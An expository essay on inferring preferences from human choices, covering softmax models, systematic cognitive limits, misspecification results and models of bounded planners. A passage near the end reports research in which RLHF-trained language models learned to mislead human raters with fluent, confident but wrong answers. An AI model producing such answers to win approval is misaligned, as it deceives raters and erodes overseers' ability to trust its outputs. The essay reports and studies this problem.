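A few samples are often good enough. Suppose that, given what a driver knows, there is a 70% chance that the bridge is a faster route to the airport than the tunnel. A driver who used all of this knowledge would always choose the bridge and be right 70% of the time. A driver who imagined a single day's traffic, and took whichever route was faster in it, would be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Imagining three days would raise this to 61%. If every probability is equally likely, one sample gives the right answer 67% of the time on average, compared with 75% for perfect calculation. Vul and colleagues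 argue that more samples are often not worth the time they take.

In this example, the driver who imagines a single day takes the better route 70% of the time, so softmax would describe their choices well. The mistakes become systematic when a rare outcome matters much more than a common one. Suppose a gamble wins 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 300 with probability 0.05. Its average payoff is 9.5 − 15 = −5.5, so someone who cares only about the average should refuse it.

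Now suppose the person imagines k outcomes and accepts if their average is positive. For any k up to 30, a single imagined loss makes the average negative, so the person accepts only if they imagine no losses. The probability of this is 0.95^k, which is 95% for one imagined outcome, 77% for five and 36% for twenty. An observer who sees someone accept such gambles 77% of the time, and assumes that they weighed both outcomes correctly, infers a taste for risk, concluding that the person either enjoys gambling enough to make up for an average loss of 5.5 or treats a loss of 300 as if it were less than 190.

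Swapping the gains and losses reverses the person's apparent attitude to risk. A gamble that loses 10 with probability 0.95 and wins 300 with probability 0.05 has a mean of +5.5. The person who imagines five outcomes now refuses it 77% of the time, and so appears to dislike risk. In both cases, they tend to overlook rare events.

Imagining more outcomes doesn't steadily reduce the mistake either. In the original gamble, the probability of accepting falls to 21% at k = 30 but jumps to 52% at k = 32, because 31 gains of 10 outweigh one loss of 300. The probability is still 26% with 100 imagined outcomes, far more than anyone is likely to consider before placing a bet.

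These numbers assume that people imagine each outcome as often as it occurs. But *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* reports that extreme events affect decisions more strongly than moderate ones. If the loss of 300 came to mind four times as often as it happened, the person who imagines five outcomes would accept the gamble only 33% of the time. To correct for sampling, a learner therefore needs to know how many outcomes the person imagines and which ones come to mind most easily.

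### Imprecise impressions of amounts

A person can consider every outcome and still have only a rough sense of how large each one is. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2020), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, use this imprecision to explain why people's choices between gambles are partly random and why people are cautious even when they could win or lose very little. Economists' usual explanation for caution, that an extra dollar matters less to someone who is richer, fails for small gambles because winning $22 does not make anyone noticeably richer.

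In this model, a person gets a noisy impression of the logarithm of each amount, so the errors are proportional to the amounts, and $10 and $11 are as hard to tell apart as $100 and $110. An unusually large impression is more likely to be too high than too low, so the person pulls every impression towards the amounts they usually encounter. They keep only a fraction β of each impression's distance from the usual amount, and β is smaller when the impressions are noisier.

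Suppose that the person is choosing between a sure amount s and a gamble that pays r with probability p and otherwise nothing. They take the gamble if p times their estimate of r is greater than their estimate of s. In the form that Garcia (2019), in *Predicting Risk Attitudes from the Precision of Mental Magnitude Representation*, gives, the probability that they take it is

P(gamble) = Φ( [ln(r/s) − (1/β) · ln(1/p)] / (√2 · v) )

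where v is the amount of noise in each impression. The function Φ converts the expression in brackets into a probability, which is 50% at zero and approaches 100% as the expression grows.

Suppose a person must choose between a sure $10 and a coin flip for $22, with made-up values of β = 0.8 and v = 0.25. The gamble is worth $11 on average, but the formula gives only a 41% chance that the person takes it. The prize is 2.2 times the sure amount, but it seems only about 1.9 times as large because the person pulls both amounts towards the usual ones. A coin flip has to offer at least twice the sure amount to be worth taking. The person would accept half the time only if the prize were about $23.80.

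A learner that assumes exact perception would wrongly infer that this person's utility for money rises more slowly than the money does. As with the forgotten restaurant, adding softmax noise would not correct the mistake, because in the model the same noise makes the person both inconsistent and cautious. Khaw and colleagues tested the model against how often people chose each option in a laboratory experiment. They regard the caution as the best response to imprecise impressions, though researchers debate whether such shortcuts are the best available.

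### The effect of time, practice and stakes

If people make fewer mistakes when they have more time, more practice or more at stake, a learner can infer their preferences more accurately by giving more weight to choices made under those conditions. The best evidence is for practice. Van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play four-in-a-row against computer opponents in five sessions. By the last session, players planned about one move deeper than in the first and overlooked fewer patterns. Their strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention.

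The same trend appeared in 1,000 people who played the game on a phone app in their own time. Over each user's first 100 games, depth rose by a little under one move. A learner that assumes depth is constant could mistake this improvement for a change in what the player wants.

Researchers have argued for decades about whether chess experts search further ahead or recognise more patterns. When de Groot asked players to think aloud in the 1940s, he found no difference in search between stronger and weaker ones. In other experiments, time pressure and counting backwards hurt experts more than novices, which suggests that experts depend on search. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, regard the four-in-a-row results as an important contribution to this debate. Van Opheusden and colleagues think both sides may be right, because players who recognise patterns faster have time to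 search further. Kuperwajs and colleagues think it is still unclear how far findings from such games apply to other kinds of planning.

Extra time does not necessarily make decisions more accurate. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave another 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Players looked about 0.6 of a move further ahead with the longest limit than with the shortest, but they did not play any better. With 20 seconds they overlooked more patterns, which seems to have cancelled out the benefit of looking further ahead.

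People do think for longer when more thought is useful. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an analysis of 12.5 million online chess games in which players spent more time on positions where searching deeper led a computer to a better move. The effect was greater in stronger players. This suggests that people should make fewer planning mistakes in decisions they recognise as important, although the four-in-a-row results are a reason not to treat thinking time as proof of accuracy.

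Pruning did not respond to incentives in this way. The volunteers in Huys and colleagues' experiment were just as likely to stop thinking ahead when they came to a large loss whether or not stopping cost them money. But each took part for only an hour and a half, so the experiment can't show whether months of experience would change this.

Raising the stakes may not reduce mistakes caused by imprecise impressions either. The formula for the coin flip depends only on the ratio of the two amounts. If the choice is between $100 and a coin flip for $220, the person still takes the gamble 41% of the time, even though refusing it now costs $10 on average instead of $1. Softmax would predict fewer mistakes at the higher stakes.

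In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford instead asked people how much they would pay for a lottery. The size of the prize affected whether people bid above or below the lottery's average value, and by how much. Bids can switch from above to below in this way when people's impressions of the prize are pulled towards a usual amount. With β = 0.8 and a usual amount of $20, a $5 prize seems like $6.60 and a $100 prize seems like about $72. The person would therefore overpay for a chance at the small prize and underpay for a chance at the large one, and an observer would conclude that they enjoy small risks and fear large ones.

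## The view that mistakes can be treated as random noise

Most researchers who infer rewards from behaviour use softmax, although it has no term for forgetting, shallow planning or imprecise perception. They have good practical reasons, and some argue that softmax is itself a model of a person with limited resources.

### One formula with one parameter

Softmax needs a utility for each option and a single number, α, for how noisy the choices are. A model of forgetting also needs a recall rate for every option, and a model of planning needs a depth and perhaps a separate rule for losses. Researchers have to estimate these extra quantities from the same choices.

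Softmax also applies to many kinds of evidence. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody listed the options. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it continue, so the learner compares the robot's planned path with one on which it stops and stays where it is. Someone who demonstrates a task has chosen one path from all those they could have shown. Softmax turns each choice into evidence about the same reward function, so the learner can combine them.

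Milli warns that a learner may be wrong about which options the person was choosing from, as it was with the forgotten restaurant.

### A derivation from the cost of information

The best theoretical argument for softmax is that it is the optimal way to choose when precision takes effort. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) starts with a person who has default probabilities p₀(x) of choosing each option x before thinking. Thinking changes these to p(x), and the change takes effort.

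Three assumptions determine the formula for the utility lost in narrowing down the possibilities. The loss depends only on probabilities, is larger for less probable outcomes, and adds up over steps, so that going from eight options to one loses as much as halving the set three times. Only a logarithm has all three properties. The loss from settling on an outcome with probability p is therefore −(1/α) · ln p, where 1/α is the utility lost per unit of information.

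The person then chooses p to maximise expected utility minus the average cost of moving away from the default:

Σ p(x) · U(x) − (1/α) · Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / p₀(x) )

The probabilities have to sum to one, which adds a constant λ to the calculation. At the maximum, a small change in any p(x) makes no difference, so

U(x) − (1/α) · [ ln( p(x) / p₀(x) ) + 1 ] − λ = 0

Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(α · U(x))

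If the person initially favours no option, p₀ is the same for every option and cancels out, which leaves softmax. When information takes no effort to get, α is infinite and the person always picks the best option. When it takes a great deal of effort, α is close to zero and they stick to their default.

For the diner who values restaurant A at 2 and B at 1, with α = 2, always choosing A gives a value of 2 minus an information penalty of 0.35, for a net 1.65. Tossing a coin has no penalty and gives an average of 1.5. Choosing A 88% of the time, as softmax predicts, gives an average of 1.88 minus a penalty of 0.16, for a net 1.72, the highest possible. Occasionally choosing B is then not really a mistake, because avoiding it would increase the penalty by more than it would increase the average value.

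*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) interprets the cost more physically, as a limit on how much information can pass from the decision to the part of the body or machine that carries it out. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) extends the trade-off to sequences of decisions.

Milli reaches the same formula with fewer assumptions about the person. The observer assumes only that the person's average reward falls short of the best possible by some amount, and picks the most spread-out probabilities that fit this assumption. These are the softmax probabilities, and a larger shortfall means a lower α. The diner's α of 2 corresponds to a shortfall of 0.12.

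Both derivations support softmax less strongly than they first appear to. Under Milli's method, an observer assumes nothing beyond what they know, but observers often know more than plain softmax takes into account. If an observer knows that people forget restaurants they haven't visited recently, the method requires including that fact, and the result is no longer plain softmax.

In Ortega and Braun's derivation, the penalty depends on how far the final choice is from the default, not on how hard it was to work out what each option is worth. If two restaurants have equal utility, the derivation treats them the same even when one is obviously good and the other is good only because of what it lets the diner afford next week, though real planners would miss the second more often.

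Choices also depend on the default. A diner whose habits gave A a default probability of 7% would visit it 35% of the time despite preferring it by a full unit, just as the forgetful diner does. The general formula can therefore represent systematic mistakes, but the learner would need to know the default, and most applications of softmax assume it is uniform.

### The same formula in language-model training

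Developers use softmax to train language models on human ratings. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the process. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

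The usual formula for the comparison gives the probability that a rater prefers answer X to answer Y as

P(X over Y) = exp(α · r(X)) / [ exp(α · r(X)) + exp(α · r(Y)) ] = 1 / [ 1 + exp(−α · (r(X) − r(Y))) ]

where r is the reward. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It is the softmax rule for two options, as Milli's comparison of feedback types makes plain, and so it is also the formula for the diner choosing between two restaurants. If 88% of raters prefer X, the reward model should score it higher by 2/α. Developers can set α to 1, because any other value would only change the units of reward.

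This kind of training therefore assumes that raters' mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference between the answers grows. It also assumes that one answer is always at least as good as the other. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a rater may find two answers impossible to compare, for instance because one is kinder and the other more complete. A rater who has to choose anyway may choose differently each time and so seem less rational than they are. If their choices split evenly, the formula gives both answers the same reward, although the rater never judged them equally good.

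### What softmax makes of a procrastinator

A simulation by Steinhardt and Evans shows what can go wrong when delay is systematic. Alice puts off a tedious task until the last of nine days. Doing the task lowers her utility by 1 that day and brings a reward R later, minus a tiny penalty for each day she has waited. The learner knows the size of that loss and has to infer R. Without noise, a rational person would do the task on the first day if she cared enough about it, and otherwise never.

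A simplified calculation shows why, after six days, the softmax learner assigned such a high probability to Alice not caring about the task. Suppose the learner starts with even odds between only two possibilities, that finishing is worth 4 to Alice or that it is worth nothing. It assumes α = 5 and ignores the tiny penalty for waiting. If finishing is worth 4, working today and working tomorrow are almost equally good, so softmax predicts that Alice will wait about half the time. The probability that she waits six days in a row is 1.6%. If finishing is worth nothing, that probability is 95%. After six days, the odds are about 61 to 1 that Alice does not care about the task, and after eight days they are 240 to 1.

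On day nine she does it. Someone who did not care would have had a 0.7% chance of doing it that day, so the odds fall to 1.6 to 1. After nine days of watching, the learner's odds are almost back where they started. The learner in the full simulation also ended with an estimate of R close to its original one.

The second learner in the simulation allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of something falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. For example, Alice might divide the value of anything t days away by 1 + t. If the reward of 4 arrives two days after she does the work, working today seems worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33, while working tomorrow seems worth −1/2 + 4/4 = 0.5. She therefore puts it off, and does so again the next day because the comparison is the same. On day nine she can't put it off any longer, so she does the work, since 0.33 is better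 than nothing. This learner can therefore treat a last-minute finish as consistent with caring about the task.

Delay could have other causes, such as forgetting the task until the deadline, so allowing for hyperbolic discounting does not prove that it is the right explanation. The simulation also includes only one imaginary person, so it shows how a softmax learner can fail but does not measure how often this happens.

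If softmax is a bad model of how someone chooses, a learner that uses it may not soon find out, because a bad model can still predict well. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that thinks the person enjoys boring work will predict 99% of their days correctly. A learner that understands the goal could do better, but a small error in its account of how the work leads to the goal might make it less accurate than the first learner. Steinhardt and Evans accept that the details of how the person works could reveal the goal, but they note that simple models of language, which ignored grammar, long predicted the next word better than models built on sentence structure.

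### Which departures leave the inferred reward intact

Alice's behaviour is far from softmax. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a learner cannot generally count on even small departures being safe. They assume that the learner knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation, so any error comes from the choice model and not from a shortage of data. They compare reward functions by how they rank policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. Their distance measure runs from 0 to 1, and 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

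If the person follows softmax and the learner's only error is a wrong value of α, the learner still ranks every policy correctly, because changing α just scales the utilities up or down.

For other departures, Skalse and Abate give an exact condition. The inferred reward is guaranteed to be within a given distance of the person's true reward only if the person always behaves like a softmax chooser whose reward is within that distance of the true one. This is because the learner infers whatever reward would have produced the behaviour under softmax, which is also why it got the forgetful diner's preference backwards.

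Softmax does better if the learner only needs to know which action is best in each situation. It ranks actions by how often the person takes them, so it identifies the best action whenever the person takes that action most often. Errors can otherwise follow any pattern, as long as the person sometimes takes every action. Softmax therefore still identifies the best action if the person forgets occasionally, but not if they remember only 40% of the time.

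Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small departure from the behaviour the learner expects can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. This holds for softmax and for any other choice model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward. Suppose a diner values A at 5.01 and B at 5.00. With α = 2, they choose A 50.5% of the time. If a slight habit lowers this to 49.5%, the learner infers that they prefer B.

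Acting on that mistake would lower the diner's reward by only 0.01 per meal, so the example is less alarming than the theorem makes it seem. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the overall scale of rewards, so it treats this reversal as the largest possible error. They acknowledge that their measure is strict and that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

Two further theorems, which are harder to dismiss, show that a learner can make large errors if it is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future or where the person's actions lead. In either case, the learner cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1.

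An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen with discounting. A person who values next year at 0.90 times this year is offered a gain of 900 now in exchange for a loss of 1,000 next year. The person is indifferent, because the discounted loss is also 900. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.91 can explain the indifference only by misjudging one of the amounts, for example by inferring that the gain is worth 910. If everything else the person cares about is worth 1 or 2, this error of 10 outweighs it. With larger amounts, an even smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect.

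These theorems matter for cognitive bounds because someone who plans only a few steps ahead gives later consequences too little weight, and someone who has forgotten that a road is closed is wrong about where it leads. To a softmax learner, such people look much like people with an unexpected discount rate or unexpected beliefs. But the theorems concern what a learner can guarantee, and the worst cases may be rare. Few people's preferences consist mainly of huge gains and losses that cancel out. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, provided the learner does not also rule out the true one.

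### How much small errors matter on average

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, because they look at average errors as well as the worst case. Their worst case is also bad. When actions are continuous, they can construct, for any set of observed actions, a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner expects but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. However, the construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions the learner observed, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

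They then prove that, under a further condition, the average error is limited:

average squared error in reward ≤ (2/c) · average divergence

The divergence measures how badly the learner's choice model would predict the person's actions when given the true reward. The constant c is larger when the choice probabilities are more sensitive to the reward. Because the limit applies to the squared error, the divergence must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the largest average error that the formula allows.

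The condition is roughly that a person who prefers an option never switches to another because the preferred one becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues find this natural, but give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

In the forgotten restaurant example, the diner prefers A by 1. If they remember A on 95% of evenings, the learner estimates the preference at 0.82, which is a tolerable error. If they remember it on only 40%, the estimate is −0.30, so the learner wrongly concludes that they prefer the alternative. Improving a bad choice model can therefore be worthwhile even if it remains imperfect.

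Hong and colleagues tested this in simulations where a player could try for a distant goal or settle for a nearer, smaller reward. The simulated players were either short-sighted or too confident that their moves would work as intended. The learner's error about the reward shrank as its model got closer to the player's true behaviour. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game where players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad.

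The researchers also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended not to account for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the learner a series of choice models ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation. The learner's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily as its choice model got closer to the imitation.

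This evidence is encouraging but limited. The learner had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and the researchers pooled all 10 players into a single model. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and do not establish when their main condition holds. They add that the measured error between two reward functions can be small even when they rank policies in opposite ways.

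The two papers are compatible. Skalse and Abate show that a nearly correct choice model does not guarantee a nearly correct reward estimate, while Hong and colleagues show that under favourable conditions a better model tends to produce a better estimate.

### Learning from mistakes instead of averaging them out

If the learner has the right choice model, mistakes can even help it infer preferences. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges the same way whether or not they care about speed, so the learner discovers nothing about that preference. Among drivers who plan only a short way ahead, one who cares a lot about speed swerves off the road to overtake the car in front, while one who cares less merges, so the learner can tell them apart.

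In their simulation of this example, the driver had one of four possible reward functions, so guessing would give the true one a probability of 25%. The learner did no better than guessing after watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead. Its score was equivalent to giving the true reward function a probability of 44% when the driver planned five steps ahead and 50% when the driver planned three.

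Random noise can be informative too. Someone who always picks the better restaurant makes the same choice whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10. A softmax chooser sometimes picks the worse one, and how often they do so shows the size of the difference. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems an observer can learn everything about the reward from softmax behaviour but nothing from perfectly rational behaviour.

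These benefits depend on the learner knowing what kind of mistakes the person makes. When Chan and colleagues had a learner assume softmax for people with systematic biases, its conclusions could be worse than its initial beliefs. For example, if a person heads for a small reward because they haven't looked far enough ahead to see a larger one, the learner concludes that the larger one is not much better.

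However, even an imperfect model could help the learner. In many cases, it did better than with softmax if it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better if it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a steep discount rate for someone who actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps. This is a reason to make even rough estimates of limits such as the latent budgets of Jacob, Gupta and Andreas.

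All the people in these experiments were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that they could not check a learner's conclusions about real people, because nobody can observe a real person's reward function independently of what that person does and says.

Another approach keeps softmax but applies it to habits instead of single actions. In an example from Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, a person walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A standard softmax model that knows they want the shortest walk still predicts B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as a fresh accident. Laidlaw and Dragan assume instead that the person settles on a policy π with probability

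P(π) ∝ exp(α · J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. Better policies are more likely, but a person who has settled on a slightly worse one keeps to it. After four walks along route A, the model predicts a fifth.

Treating repeated visits as the result of a single choice could make a learner much less overconfident. Suppose the learner is deciding whether a diner prefers A or B by one unit, with α = 2. Under ordinary softmax, each visit to B multiplies the odds that the diner prefers B by 7.4, so 20 visits in a row make it practically certain. If the diner instead chose a regular restaurant once, with the same probabilities, and kept going there, all 20 visits together would multiply the odds by only 7.4. The learner would still lean towards B, which would be wrong if the diner had forgotten A, but later evidence could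 correct it.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The game sets the reward, so they could test the choice model alone. Softmax predicted players' next moves no better than chance in any of three kitchens. Their model adapted to each player during a game of less than three minutes, and it predicted moves nearly as well as a program trained on recordings of other people.

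This is strong evidence that ordinary softmax does not describe these players well. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that softmax cannot recover a reward from people's behavior if it cannot explain their behavior when the reward is known. They expect their own model to infer rewards better but leave that test to future work. Their model assumes that people usually choose policies close to the best one, so it does not cover someone whose memory or planning regularly leads them to choose much worse policies.

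### Raters who miss errors

The distinction between random and systematic mistakes also matters when the choices are ratings of a language model's answers. Suppose answer X is correct and answer Y contains an error that hurried raters spot only 30% of the time. Raters who spot the error prefer X 88% of the time. If those who miss it choose at random, X wins 61% of all comparisons. The reward model then underestimates how much better X is but still scores X higher.

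Now suppose Y is also more fluent and confident, so raters who miss the error prefer it 73% of the time. X then wins only 45% of comparisons, and the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. More ratings from equally hurried people would not correct this. A language model trained on such scores would learn to write fluent, confident answers whose errors are hard to spot.

Wen and colleagues report evidence of this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. To test whether an imperfect training reward was the cause, they also trained a model on a perfect reward, based on whether each answer was actually correct. They had people judge the model's answers to 160 questions. The answers were correct more often than before training, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. Training on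 the imperfect reward raised both approval and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by much more.

In the question-answering task, the perfect reward gave the model no incentive to explain itself well, so people often found its explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure. In the programming task, people became more confident, and their confidence matched the program's correctness more closely. The comparison suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. But a perfect reward requires someone to already know the right answers, so it is unavailable where nobody knows them, which is where human ratings are most useful.

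## Simulating limited planning in order to infer preferences

The softmax model describes someone who knows what every option is worth but sometimes picks the wrong one. The alternative is to simulate how the person works out what the options are worth, including the steps they skip, and then infer which preferences would have led such a planner to the person's choices.

### Planning written as a program

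Evans and colleagues model the person's planning as a short computer program with two functions. The first chooses an action by applying softmax to expected utilities, which the second calculates. An action's expected utility depends on what the person will do next, so the second function calls the first, and the two keep calling each other until the simulated plan ends.

We can model a flaw in someone's planning by changing this program. For temptation, the second function applies the same hyperbolic discounting as in the procrastinator's case, dividing a utility d steps away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means steeper discounting. The programmer also has to specify how the person predicts their own later choices. Naive planners assume they will keep weighing outcomes as they do now, while sophisticated planners foresee that whatever is close at the time will tempt them. In the code, the two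 differ only in the delay passed to the simulated next choice, which is d + 1 for a naive planner and 0 for a sophisticated one.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a naive walker with k = 1 never chooses at random and values a doughnut at 2. One doughnut store is two steps away. In the other direction, the route to a café passes a second doughnut store after three steps and reaches the café after five. The walker sets out for the café but goes into the second store on the way.

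At the start, the nearest doughnut seemed worth 2/3 and the café, whose true worth is c, seemed worth c/6. The walker passed up the nearest doughnut, so c must be more than 4. At the door of the second store, the doughnut was worth its full 2 and the café, two steps further on, seemed worth c/3. The walker gave in, so c must be less than 6. An observer who has only seen this person eat a doughnut can therefore conclude that they value the café two to three times as much as the doughnut.

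A real observer would not know k, whether the walker was naive, or how noisy their choices were. Evans and colleagues infer all of these together with the walker's utilities and beliefs about which places are open. Their learner goes through a grid of possible combinations, runs the program for each one, and calculates how probable the observed walk is under that combination. Another flaw can be added by changing the program, without changing the inference procedure.

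The learner still has to start with the map, a range of possible values for every unknown and, most importantly, the list of flaws the person might have. Checking every combination is also practical only for small problems like this one.

### How the restaurant study tested the idea

This learner produced the earlier estimate of a 0.59 probability that an agent who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once preferred the café. The probability rises if the learner's prior gives less weight to very noisy choices, because noise is the main rival explanation for the detour.

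In the paper, 54% of the human judges agreed, with a reported margin of error of 7 points. The usual formula gives a margin of about 14 points for 50 yes-or-no answers, so this result is even weaker support than the reported margin implies.

Two other experiments in the paper are more informative because they asked people to explain a walk. In one, 120 people knew that the agent had gone to the café twice before and had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as a more plausible explanation than a wish for variety or a fondness for long walks. In the other, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. They suggested temptation less often than either a mistaken belief (such as not knowing that a closer doughnut store was open) or a simple preference for the second store.

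The learner also ranked temptation below those two explanations. Temptation explains such a walk only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, such as 4 to 6 in the example above, and Bayesian inference gives less weight to an explanation that works for few values. Including a flaw in the model therefore does not make the learner attribute every choice to it.

Inferences were similarly cautious in a version of the online book's procrastination simulation. With two days left and the task still not done, a learner that assumed perfect planning apart from noise gave a probability of 0.005 that the person would do it at the last minute. A learner that allowed for temptation gave about 0.2. Its estimate was no higher because it still assigned some probability to the person planning well and not caring about the task.

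These experiments all compare the learner's inferences with those of human observers. The walker was imaginary and had no true preferences to recover, so agreement shows that the learner reasons about people somewhat as they reason about one another. Both could be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard of comparison as a priority.

### Two kinds of short-sightedness

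*Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015), a workshop paper by Evans and his co-authors, extends the same method from biases such as temptation to cognitive bounds. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (2016), the paper adds agents who judge a plan by simulating a sample of possible futures, and two kinds of agent who plan short-sightedly. The online book defines both short-sighted kinds.

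A reward-myopic person ignores rewards beyond a fixed number of steps. They choose each action as if everything will end there, then move this window forward one step and plan again. They may never climb a mountain, because each stretch is more exhausting than the last and the view from the top is always outside the window. Like the naive walker, they keep revising their plans and are wrong about what they will do later, but their short window saves a great deal of computation, which the naive walker's planning does not.

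An update-myopic person counts every future reward but plans as if they will stop learning from what they see after a fixed number of steps. In the book's example, someone in a foreign city knows a restaurant worth 3. Two others are a few blocks away, one worth 5 and one worth 0, but the person doesn't know which is which. They can judge a restaurant by how busy it is once they walk up to it, and walking reduces their total reward very little.

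A full planner expects to look through both windows and eat at the better place, so the trip is worth nearly 5. An update-myopic person plans as if they will have stopped learning by the time they arrive, so they expect to guess. A guess is worth 2.5 on average, so they don't make the trip. If they go to the familiar restaurant instead, an observer who assumes full planning must conclude that they like it almost as much as the best one in town or that they hate walking.

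Limited planning does not always do harm. When people choose repeatedly among slot machines, a planner who considers only the next reward does well as long as their choices are noisy enough to make them try different machines. A planner who expects to learn only from the next pull also does well, because one pull is enough to learn something about any machine. A rule of this second kind best predicted the players' choices in Zhang and Yu's experiment.

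### Five nights at the same restaurant

Suppose a person eats out for five nights. Restaurant X is worth 0.6 a night to them. They have never tried restaurant Y, which is equally likely to be worth v or nothing, and they would learn which after one visit. They choose X every night. What can we infer about v from this?

If the person plans for all five nights, staying with X is worth 5 × 0.6 = 3. If they try Y first, half the time it is good and they eat there every night, for a total of 5v. The other half of the time, they waste one night and return to X for four, for a total of 2.4. The average is 2.5v + 1.2, which is more than 3 if v is more than 0.72. A full planner who stays with X must therefore have a v of at most 0.72.

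If the person considers only tonight, Y is worth v/2 and X is worth 0.6, so they try Y only if v is more than 1.2. Someone with v = 1 never tries Y, and loses an average of 0.7 over the five nights. An observer who assumes full planning will conclude that v is at most 0.72 and has no reason to recommend Y. If the person plans the same way for another five nights, the observer will see the same choices and draw the same conclusion.

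More generally, someone who looks n nights ahead tries Y if v is more than 0.6 × (1 + 1/n). Looking two nights ahead instead of one lowers the threshold from 1.2 to 0.9, so most of the mistake comes from the shortest windows.

The mistake can be much larger than this, and Kumar says the workshop paper showed it could become arbitrarily bad. Suppose we change the example so that Y has only a 1% chance of being good and the person will eat out 1,000 times. A full planner tries Y if v is more than about 0.66, but a one-night planner tries it only if v is more than 60. The gap grows as Y becomes less likely to be good.

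The example also shows how the two kinds of short-sightedness differ. An update-myopic person who expects to learn from tonight's meal, but from nothing later, behaves exactly like the full planner, because one visit to Y reveals everything. The same person would make a mistake in the foreign city, where learning comes only after a walk.

A learner that considers both planners reaches a more careful conclusion than one that assumes full planning. Suppose it starts with even odds between a full planner and a one-night planner, and treats every value of v from 0 to 2 as equally likely. A full planner would choose X on all five nights for 36% of those values, and a one-night planner for 60%. After seeing X chosen on all five nights, the learner assigns a 62.5% probability to the person being a one-night planner and 25% to v being above 0.72. By its estimate, Y is still probably not worth trying,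 but later evidence could change that. The observer who assumed full planning has given v = 1 a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise.

The online book runs a similar simulation with a person who can have chocolate or try an option that has a 30% chance of being champagne, worth 20, and is otherwise worth nothing. The person picks chocolate. With two choices to make, a full planner would do this only if chocolate was worth more than 9.2, and with nine choices only if it was worth more than 15.9. A learner that assumes full planning therefore infers a stronger liking for chocolate when the person has more choices to make. By a simplified calculation from the book's settings, its average estimate of chocolate's value rises from about 15.5 to 19. A learner that allows for a short planning window stays close to 15, because it can attribute the person's failure to try the other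 option to short-sightedness.

### Inferring how much planning someone did

In these examples, each person always looks the same distance ahead, but real people think harder about some decisions than others. Jacob and colleagues allow for this by treating the amount of planning as a hidden quantity, called a latent inference budget, that can change with every decision.

One example is a person in a maze who heads for an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. When finding the orange star requires a harder search, the person heads for the blue one, even though the route to the orange star hasn't become longer. A perfect planner with fixed preferences couldn't make both choices. Softmax can't account for the difference either, because it doesn't depend on how hard the search is.

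Suppose finding the orange star takes two steps of search in easy mazes and six in hard ones. The person searches three steps deep three-quarters of the time and eight steps deep otherwise. They will go for the orange star in every easy maze and in a quarter of the hard ones. A learner that models these search limits can explain both rates by a constant preference for orange. It could then help the person by pointing them toward the orange star at the start.

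The method requires a search procedure that the person can stop at any moment and still get an answer from, however rough. Computer scientists call this an anytime algorithm. For a candidate set of rewards, the learner runs the procedure and records what the person would do if they stopped after one step, after two, and so on. It then averages over the possible stopping points:

P(a | s) = Σ_β P(β | η) · P(a | s, R, β)

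Here a is the action, s the situation, R the rewards and β the budget. The parameter η describes how often a person, or a group of similar people, uses each budget. The learner adjusts R and η together to find the combination that best explains the recorded actions. Considering every budget up to 20 takes hardly more computation than considering 20 alone, because a search of 20 steps includes all the shorter ones.

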